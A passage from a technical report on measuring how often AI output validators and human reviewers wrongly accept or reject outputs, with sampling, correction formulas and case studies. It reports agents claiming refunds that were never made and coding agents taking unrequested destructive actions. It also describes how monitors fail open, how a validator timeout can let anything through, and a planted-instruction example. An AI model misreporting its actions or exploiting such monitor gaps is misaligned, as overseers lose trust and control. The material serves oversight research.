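The bias can even reverse a relationship. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes three models trained to predict from a heart trace which patients would need a blocked artery treated, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among untested patients. The untested patients had no diagnosis, so the study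 used later heart attacks and similar events as a stand-in, and part of the drop may come from this change of outcome. The paper's explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal-looking trace only when something else worries them, so among tested patients a normal trace can become a sign of disease.

A validator trained on reviewed outputs could learn the same kind of false lesson. If staff open an ordinary-looking reply only after a customer complains, most of the ordinary-looking replies in the training data will be bad.

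Reviewing only rejections also encourages staff to loosen the validator, because each exception they add removes an error they can see, while any false acceptances it causes stay hidden. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) found such a pattern in a public collection of cyberattack detection rules, where maintainers added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they removed them.

### Silent failures in one agent system

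The most detailed record of errors that automated checks missed comes from a single system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. It had about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which used language models to write digests and send them to the user, and its defences included 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. The study covers all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went through a period when something was broken but every automated indicator was green, and ended in a full written analysis.

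A person reading the output as an ordinary user discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by remarking that a digest looked shallow. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one incident, a logging mistake put web error messages in place of the notes a language model was meant to summarise. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it out as a routine digest while every test passed.

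For months, the software looked for the code of 67 checks in the wrong field, found none, ran empty code and recorded a pass. The fault emerged only when Wu deliberately broke something that a new check was supposed to guard and no alarm followed. In the 60-day incident, macOS blocked the diagnostic tools from reading the failing disk, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

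Many of the 22 incidents were jobs that failed or never ran, so not all of them are false acceptances of a particular output. Wu excluded anything the tests caught, so the tests' near-zero share of discoveries follows from that choice and doesn't show that tests are useless. The 70% is rough and may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu also classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had helped build the system and write the paper. The study omits failures that were still silent in June, so the longest silences may exceed 60 days.

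Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, then tried to automate the reader with an observer that applies five fixed rules to the assistant's output. If a rule fires, an AI judge examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no user-facing text for such an observer to read. In an offline test, the fixed rules alone caught all six examples of known failures and raised no alarm on four good texts, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure.

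The observer raised no alarms in 12 recorded days of live use, when its verdicts counted towards the system's quality scores. Wu had committed in advance to calling its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) undefined in that case, instead of presenting the absence of false alarms as a success. This was right, because an observer that can't detect anything would also have raised no alarms.

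The observer also had ten silent failures. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of a sound report and flagged the report as cut off because the excerpt ended mid-word. On the day it went live, it reported that its findings affected the quality scores, but the software added the findings too late to have any effect. People found these faults by auditing the code or by reading the observer's reports sceptically.

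A later incident in the same system shows how a false rejection can surface. A quality check compared the number of rated items with the number of input items, a ratio that had been meaningless since the report format changed four months earlier. The check rejected and discarded a correct report, and the user received an alert instead. The error was visible because someone was expecting a report. If the system had generated another one without sending an alert, probably nobody would have looked.

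All of this evidence comes from one system with one operator. It can show that thousands of checks may pass while errors a reader would notice remain, but it does not provide a rate that another organisation could use.

### When the validator returns no verdict

Validators also crash, time out or return something the software can't read. A system that then lets the output through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

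Weng and colleagues found a safety check that fails open in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An optional component uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the component returns "allow". Five of its six possible outcomes allow the action. Two later safeguards would block the action if a check crashed, but they don't trigger because the component has already turned the crash into an ordinary "allow". Across the systems the researchers studied, failing open accounted for 44% of the conflicts they found between the code and what it should have guaranteed.

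*PolicyGuard* (2026), by contrast, describes a filter that stops confidential data from leaving a company in prompts to coding agents. The filter blocks the prompt after a ten-second timeout, a connection error or any answer it doesn't recognise. The stated reason is that a leak can't be undone, while a needless block only inconveniences a developer.

The earlier cost rule also applies when the validator returns no verdict. The best estimate of the probability that a reply is unfit is then the base rate, 5%. Releasing the reply costs the support desk €0.90 on average (5% of €18) and stopping it costs €1.90 (95% of €2), so the desk should fail open if rerunning the check doesn't help. For replies about medication, where an error costs €98, releasing an unchecked reply costs €4.90 on average, so the desk should fail closed. Both calculations assume that replies that crash the validator are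 no more likely to be unfit than others. They may well be if garbled text causes crashes, and an attacker who can make the validator time out can get anything past a system that fails open.

Failing open is also much harder to notice. Suppose the validator returns no verdict on 3% of the desk's replies. If the desk fails closed, daily rejections rise from 495 to about 780 and somebody will ask why. If it fails open and logs each missing verdict as an acceptance, rejections fall to about 480, well within normal daily variation, and about 12 more unfit replies go out than usual. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, observes that loud failures get fixed because monitoring catches them, while silent ones go unflagged and persist.

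A desk that fails open can make these failures visible by logging "no verdict" separately from acceptances and rejections, and by raising an alarm when the share of these results grows. This works only if the validator's software reports the failure accurately. In Wu's system, a scan for leaked passwords and keys gave the same "no leaks" message whether it had found nothing or had been unable to run.

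## Estimating the errors from logs and manual review

To learn how often its validator is wrong, the support desk must have people judge a sample of past replies, both accepted and rejected, and compare their labels with the verdicts. It needs to start keeping records before the review, because nobody can review a rejected draft that the software has deleted.

### What the log has to hold

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets general requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. To judge a verdict later, the desk needs at least the following:

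| What the log records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact output, including rejected drafts and failed retries | Reviewers have nothing to judge, and false rejections leave no trace |
| What the validator saw, such as the customer's question and the permissions then in force | Nobody can tell a misjudgment from missing information |
| The versions of the generator, validator, instructions and standard, and the threshold | An audit mixes the results of different validators |
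| The score and the verdict, with "no verdict" as a separate value | Crashes look like verdicts, and narrow errors look like confident ones |
| What the software did next: sent, blocked, edited or retried | Nobody knows whether the customer received the reply |
| Any override, with the person and the time | An audit counts a person's decision as the validator's |

Logging the score as well as the verdict it determines lets the desk use one set of human labels to estimate the error rates at several thresholds. A slightly stricter threshold would stop unfit replies that had scored just short of the current one, but not those that had scored as safe as everything else.

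Agents need more detailed records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log each tool call with its parameters and outcome, as well as the plans the agent rejected. An approval should be tied to the exact action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a logged confirmation from a permission that covers specific arguments. A note that a manager "approved the refund" is of little use if a reader can't tell whether the amount was €75 or €750. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes linking each version and configuration to the people who approved it.

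Logs can lose records without anyone noticing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that 9.66% of records silently disappeared when two processes wrote to one log at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. If the desk lost only 5% of its acceptances, about 475 replies a day would be missing from the log, nearly five times as many as the unfit replies it releases. Random losses would do little harm to an estimate, but losses may well cluster at busy times or in long conversations, where errors could also be more common. The desk can detect missing records by comparing the log with an independent count, such as the number of messages its mail server sent. Tamper-evident storage reveals later changes to an entry, but not entries that were never written.

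Evidence about a system shouldn't come only from that system. The agents in Advani's study announced refunds that were not in the database, and a log built from their messages would have included those refunds. A separate component that every action has to pass through can write the record instead. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested such a component in *Auditable Agents*, and it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. When ordinary logs were missing, they could recover only part of the information needed to assign responsibility.

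Complete logs are also a privacy risk. The desk's records contain names, addresses and whatever customers say about their health or money, and rejected drafts may include the personal data that led the validator to block them. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the text for a few months, long enough for most complaints to arrive, and then only a random sample, with restricted access. Some organisations also have legal duties to keep logs. If customers can have their records deleted, the desk should keep an anonymous count of the deletions, because people who received a bad reply may be more likely to request deletion. Removing personal details automatically can destroy evidence, since a reviewer can't tell whether a reply gave the right address if the address is gone.

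### Sampling both accepted and rejected replies

Suppose the desk randomly samples 300 of a day's 9,505 accepted replies and 100 of its 495 rejected ones. Reviewers find 3 unfit replies in the accepted sample and 81 in the rejected sample.

| | Replies | Reviewed | Found unfit | Replies each one stands for | Estimated unfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,505 | 300 | 3 | 31.7 | 95 |
| Rejected | 495 | 100 | 81 | 4.95 | 401 |

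The estimated false acceptance rate is 95 / (95 + 401), or 19%. The 19 fit replies among the reviewed rejections represent 94 of about 9,504 fit replies, so the estimated false rejection rate is 1%. Both estimates are close to the true rates of 20% and 1%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a false acceptance rate of 3 / 84, or 3.6%, and a false rejection rate of 19 / 316, or 6%. This is the verification bias described earlier, and it arises because the desk reviewed a fifth of its rejections but only about 3% of its acceptances.

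The 19% is very uncertain, because it rests on three replies. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 300 runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, which means between 20 and 275 unfit releases a day and a false acceptance rate between about 5% and 41%. (This treats the 81% as exact, which makes little difference.)

The desk could be releasing many unfit replies even if it found none in the 300. If a share p of the accepted replies is unfit, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3/n for a sample of n. One percent of the 9,505 accepted replies is 95 unfit releases a day, as many as the desk estimated after finding three. So a clean audit of this size can't rule out a false acceptance rate of 19%.

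The method works with unequal chances of selection, provided that the desk knows each reply's chance and none is zero. The desk then weights each label by 1 divided by that chance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) combines such weights with a model that predicts the missing labels, and shows that the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is wrong. Replies that staff open because a customer complained are worth reading, but the desk should leave them out of this calculation because their chance of selection is unknown.

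If the desk knows each reply's chance of being selected, it can read a larger share of the replies where it expects errors. Suppose that 1,500 of the accepted replies scored close to the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 unfit ones. If the desk takes 137 of its 300 readings from those 1,500 and the other 163 from the remaining 8,005, its estimate is as precise as one from 520 replies drawn at random from all the accepted replies. Choi and colleagues point out that the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because they only sort the replies into groups. But a poor division of the readings can make the estimate worse. When they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions from 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each confidence group and 2.5 points with numbers in proportion to the groups' sizes.

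### Why false acceptances need the larger sample

From the 100 rejected replies, the desk can estimate the false rejection rate at between 0.6% and 1.5%. Its estimate of the false acceptance rate is much less precise, at 5% to 41%, even though it comes from 300 accepted replies. Precision depends mostly on how many errors the reviewers find, and they find only about one per hundred accepted replies. To narrow the interval to roughly 14% to 25%, the desk would have to review 3,000 accepted replies and find about 30 unfit ones, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per reply.

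*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how reviewing only flagged items can hide a model's misses. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not. About 95% of the postings it flagged as remote were remote according to their text, so the model would have passed the usual check of reading flagged items. Yet it missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. For a validator, flagging corresponds to rejecting, so these misses correspond to false acceptances. The missed postings paid more than the ones it caught, largely because the model overlooked remote work mentioned once in a long advertisement, and long advertisements tend to be for better-paid jobs. As a result, estimates based on the model's labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

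The remote postings that the model missed were hard to find because they were spread among about 28,500 postings with neither a flag nor a remote-work keyword. Early in the audit, each posting read from that group represented about 300, and up to 3.3% of the group could still have been remote. After 336 had been read and none was remote, the upper limit was 0.9%, or about 250 postings. Employers' own entries were also an unreliable reference. Of the postings that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, judged by those entries, 86% were remote according to their text.

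Farahat divides the readings by Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics that makes each group's sample proportional to its size times the spread of the errors within it. For the desk's base rate, this would put 333 of 400 readings among the accepted replies and 67 among the rejected. If the first round found no errors in a group, the group appears to have no spread, so the rule would give it no further readings even though its error rate is still unknown. Farahat avoids this by assuming the highest error rate that the rule of three allows.

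### Correcting the rejection rate on other days

The audit describes only the day it covers. To follow the base rate on other days without labelling more replies, the desk can use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works like the earlier adjustment for reviewers' errors. With R for the share of replies rejected, b for the base rate, f for the false acceptance rate and g for the false rejection rate, the formula given earlier for the share rejected becomes

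R = b(1 − f) + (1 − b)g

Solving for b gives

b = (R − g) / (1 − f − g)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this form for a failure rate, and Lee and colleagues use an equivalent form for the share of correct answers.

Suppose that a month later 8% of replies are unfit and the validator's error rates haven't changed. The validator now rejects 7.32% of replies. With the audit's estimates of 19.2% for f and 0.99% for g, the correction gives a base rate of 6.33 / 79.8, or 7.9%. The audit's uncertainty carries over to this estimate. If f is 5%, the base rate is 6.7% and the desk releases about 30 unfit replies a day, but if f is 41%, the base rate is 10.9% and the desk releases about 440. On the day of the audit, the correction adds no information because it returns 4.96%, the same figure as the weighted audit.

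Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for anyone who reports scores from an AI judge. The raw acceptance rate is too high when a generator's true share of fit outputs is below f / (f + g), and too low when it is above. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, that threshold is 75%. If a generator improved from 50% to 90% correct, this judge's acceptance rate would rise only from 60% to 84%.

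Their confidence interval allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the rejection rate. In the symbols used here, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[R(1 − R)/n + b²f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − b)²g(1 − g)/m₂] / (1 − f − g)²

where n is the number of verdicts, m₁ the number of labelled unfit outputs and m₂ the number of labelled fit ones. (The published version also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of labels, which helps in small samples.) Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. In simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, the intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 points long.

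The formula assumes that the labelled unfit outputs are a random sample of all unfit outputs. The desk chose replies by their verdicts, so its labelled unfit replies don't meet that assumption. It has to use the weighted error rates, and it can get an interval by repeatedly redrawing its accepted and rejected samples separately and recalculating each time.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the width of the interval below ten points. The example is favourable because the judge accepts 30% of the answers, the same share it would accept if all of them were wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. By the same formula, a generator that is right half the time would need roughly 640 labels with this judge.

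The desk could also use its labels on a random sample of replies and leave out the validator. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal error rates has to be right more than about 85% of the time before calibrating it can improve on this. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues found that calibrating a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and generator on text questions, and in none on questions with images. These figures leave out the work of finding enough unfit examples. If 5% of replies are unfit, finding 40 by random sampling means reading about 800.

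### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the raw rejection rate without estimating the two error rates. It adds the average error in a random labelled sample, counting each false acceptance as +1 and each false rejection as −1. If reviewers label 400 random replies and find 5 false acceptances and 3 false rejections, the estimated base rate is 4.95% + (5 − 3)/400, or 5.45%.

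Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled items are a random draw from the outputs in question. The first four rows below apply their formulas to the desk's true error rates, assuming 400 labels and a practically unlimited number of verdicts:

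| Method | 95% margin around a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points |
| The same, with the verdicts' influence tuned to reduce variance | ±1.3 points |
| Weighted audit of 300 accepted and 100 rejected replies | ±1.2 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than the other corrections because it uses the labels only to estimate the error rates, not as direct evidence of how many replies are unfit. The weighted audit does best here because it draws more of its sample from the rejected replies, where people disagree with the validator more often.

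These gains depend on the validator's verdicts being informative. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared a cheap judge with a stronger one and found that calibration corrected the cheap judge's tendency to score too high but could not make its verbosity scores informative. In a study of workers' ratings, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that adding a judge's predictions saved only a limited number of labels.

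The ranking changes when the labels are old. On the day with 8% unfit replies, prediction-powered inference with the earlier audit's labels would give 7.3%, because it assumes that the average mistake hasn't changed. That assumption fails even with the same validator, since more unfit replies mean more false acceptances. Rogan–Gladen gives 7.9%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, their estimator, unlike the alternatives, stayed unbiased as the share of correct answers in the labelled set moved from 25% to 75% while the true share stayed at 50%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in a separate test against its own score-calibration method, which was off by up to 14 points under such shifts. Rogan–Gladen was off by less than one point, but needed far more labels for the same precision. The desk should therefore use the weighted audit or prediction-powered inference when it has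 fresh labels, and Rogan–Gladen on the days in between.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the validator's error rates change, which can happen just because the outputs are different. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web agents had false rejection rates of 12–16% on the shortest third of the agents' runs and 52–82% on the longest. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore look worse than it is, even after correction. In their own partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every agent's results with the same two error rates gave estimates that were off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates from random audits of each agent were off by less than 0.3 points on average.

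The correction can rank a worse model above a better one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, 1 − f − g, the rough measure of discrimination introduced earlier, was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one first with high confidence. The correction divides by 1 − f − g, so a low value magnifies every mistake in f and g. If the value is close to zero, as it was for Anthropic's classifier on the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote, no correction can recover a base rate from the verdicts. Fiedler recommends reporting the measure separately for each model, which requires labels for each model and so reduces the saving.

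### Blinding the reviewers and planting known errors

All these calculations treat the reviewers' labels as correct. A reviewer who can see that the validator rejected a reply may look for a reason to agree, which would make the validator seem more accurate than it is. The desk should hide the verdict, the score and any explanation from reviewers, and shuffle the accepted and rejected replies together.

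Farahat's audit offers some evidence that seeing the salary influences people's judgments. A person judged whether each of the first 200 postings was for a remote job, first with the salary visible and later with it hidden. The person's "remote" labels rose with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible. The interval for the difference only just excludes zero, and practice may explain part of the difference because the blind reading always came second. An AI reader that judged the postings both ways showed no such effect.

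Blinding is hard to do completely. Farahat first hid every sentence that mentioned pay, which in 6–12% of postings also removed the words showing that the job was remote. Reviewers may be able to guess the verdict on a support reply from masked words or an apology for an earlier failed attempt. Blinding also doesn't help with mistakes that reviewers and the validator share, such as relying on the same out-of-date refund policy.

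Planting replies known to be unfit can help estimate how many the reviewers miss. Suppose the desk adds 20 such replies to the 300 accepted ones, and the reviewers catch 16. If they also catch 80% of the other unfit replies, the three they found imply 3.75 in the sample, and the desk releases about 119 unfit replies a day instead of 95. With only 20 planted replies, the true share they catch could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and it probably varies with the kind of error. The same adjustment fails for the rejected replies, because it would turn the 81 found unfit into 101 when only 100 were read. The unfit replies that the validator catches are presumably easier for people to recognise too.

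The desk can also run replies it knows are unfit through the validator, as long as it stops them before they reach a customer and leaves them out of the statistics. This is a good way to discover that a check has stopped working, as Wu did by deliberately breaking something, but it gives a poor estimate of the false acceptance rate because it covers only errors that somebody has thought of or already caught. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed a much smaller share of synthetic attempts to leak data than of real overreaching actions.

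Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, used separate cases to tune and test a validator for scientific software. They adjusted it on 35,873 constructed cases, froze it, and then compared it with blinded human reviewers on 200 other cases, half of them valid. It accepted 2 of the 100 invalid cases and rejected 2 of the 100 valid ones. The constructed cases couldn't have provided a fair error rate, because the developers had tuned the validator on them. With only 100 test cases of each kind, each true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%.

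### Repeating the audit

The desk should repeat the audit when the generator, validator, prompt or threshold changes, or when customers start asking about a new product. Rescoring the stored set of old replies detects changes in the validator, but checking how the validator handles a new generator's mistakes requires labeling some of that generator's replies.

A repeat audit of the same size will detect only large changes. Suppose an update doubles the false acceptance rate to 40%, so that 200 unfit replies go out each day. A second sample of 300 accepted replies would contain about six unfit ones on average, but there is a 13% chance that it would contain three or fewer, in which case the desk would see no deterioration. Reviewing 30 accepted replies every day spreads out the work and gives the 3,000 readings needed for the narrower interval after 100 days, but only if nothing important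 changes during that time.

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one check at a sample size fixed in advance. Reviewers who work daily may be tempted to check it each morning and stop when it looks good, but repeated checks make it less reliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval after every output, up to 3,000 outputs per audit. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. A desk that doesn't want the extra width can decide in advance how many replies to review and calculate an ordinary interval once, at the end.

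## How often human reviewers are wrong

The error rates used so far for the support desk's reviewers are invented. Researchers can measure real ones as they would a validator's, by giving people outputs whose correct label is known. Measured rates range from one in eight cancers missed by radiologists to six in seven dangerous commands approved by software testers.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

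With manual permissions, a coding agent asks its user before it takes a risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people handle these requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval had no effect.

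Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, a false acceptance rate of 86.4%. Auto mode's classifier, the two-stage judge described earlier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
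| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, so blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier refused would still have left 110. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. A shortfall this large would be unlikely by chance if all the commands were different, though Anthropic does not say how many distinct commands it used. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and software.

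### Objections to the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. It recorded the testers' decisions, and small counting errors can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%. The choice of commands matters more, because they were clearly dangerous and the classifier is meant to block commands of that kind. On the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote, the classifier accepted most of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. Developers often know whether they wanted an action, while the classifier has to infer this from the conversation. The testers had little of this advantage, because they weren't working on their own projects.

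They also had little to lose, since someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable might reasonably approve a command that would wreck it. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, so the false acceptance rate for developers at work could be higher or lower than 86.4%.

The comparison also measures only false acceptances, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the classifier blocked them in the same sessions. Figures from elsewhere give a rough estimate of both rates. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and in Anthropic's March test the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With those rates, a rough measure of discrimination (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) would be about 0.11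 for the testers and 0.89 for the classifier. The missing figures are therefore unlikely to reverse the ranking for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists instructions planted by attackers. His example is a software package whose documentation tells the agent to download malicious files before running the tests. A person who saw only that command in a prompt would have no more reason to refuse it than the classifier would.

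### Approvals in real use

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Like the 93% it reported in March, the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness, and the 39% shows that users of the same product do object in some situations. But people reject plans for many reasons, including preferring a different approach, so the gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates doesn't measure how much danger they overlook.

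The company's other evidence comes from sessions between May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

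These percentages could mislead if the safety system flags manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the serious harm it found would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. The difference in flagging could equally run the other way, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Users also choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may work on riskier systems. The production data is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

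According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving coding agents and their users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people don't file reports when it works.

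### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. By then, the testers were refusing dangerous commands hardly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

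The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Habituation is the natural explanation, but the later group may have contained more careless testers from the start, because testers who click quickly may get through more prompts. Placing the command at a random position in a fixed number of prompts would separate the two explanations. Anthropic does not say how it chose the position.

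Developers' own accounts suggest that even those who review code carefully often approve some of an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate varied by type of action, from 21% of all respondents for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools.

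Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, but awareness is unlikely to have caused the carelessness. People who give agents more varied work may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. Approving a request without close review is an error only if the action turns out to be unfit.

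### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

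Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session:

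| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancer. The two settings differed in stakes as well as prevalence, since no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory readings. That should have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory, but they missed fewer cancers there.

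Part of the effect is good reasoning. Suppose a faint shadow doubles the odds of cancer. If half of the cases have cancer, the shadow raises the probability to 67%, but if only 1% do, the probability rises to just 2%. By the cost rule given earlier, a reviewer should therefore let more doubtful cases pass when cancer is rare. This change of threshold would raise false acceptances and lower false rejections, as in the table, though the fall in healthy cases flagged could be chance.

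Inattention is the less defensible reason for missing rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. A quarter of the screens were followed by a question about whether the participant had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The researchers measured mind wandering but didn't control it, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the difference between the groups.

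The tendency to miss targets when they are rare is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt increased the detection of rare targets. It inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

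All these experiments use images, so the percentages won't carry over to a task like finding a wrong refund period in a reply. But both kinds of task involve doubtful cases and wandering attention. At the support desk, 5% of all replies are unfit, but only about 1% of those the validator accepts are. Someone who reads only the accepted replies is therefore looking for rarer errors than someone who reads everything, and may miss a larger share of them. The effect also complicates testing reviewers with planted errors. Adding 20 unfit replies to a sample of 300 that already contains three raises the share of unfit replies from 1% to about 7%. Reviewers who catch 80% of the planted errors may catch a smaller share in ordinary work.

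### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees a machine's verdict can make two further kinds of mistake, both known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the standard terms "errors of commission" for following wrong advice and "errors of omission" for missing a problem the machine failed to flag. An employee at the support desk makes an error of commission by discarding a good reply because the validator rejected it, and an error of omission by overlooking a bad reply because the validator accepted it.

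*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed that an aid can make people worse at a task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

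Competing work makes this more likely. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) find that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A programmer who gets a permission prompt while solving another problem is in this position.

Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column gives the rough measure of discrimination, on the assumption that every wrong rating after a wrong suggestion came from following it:

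| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.00 |
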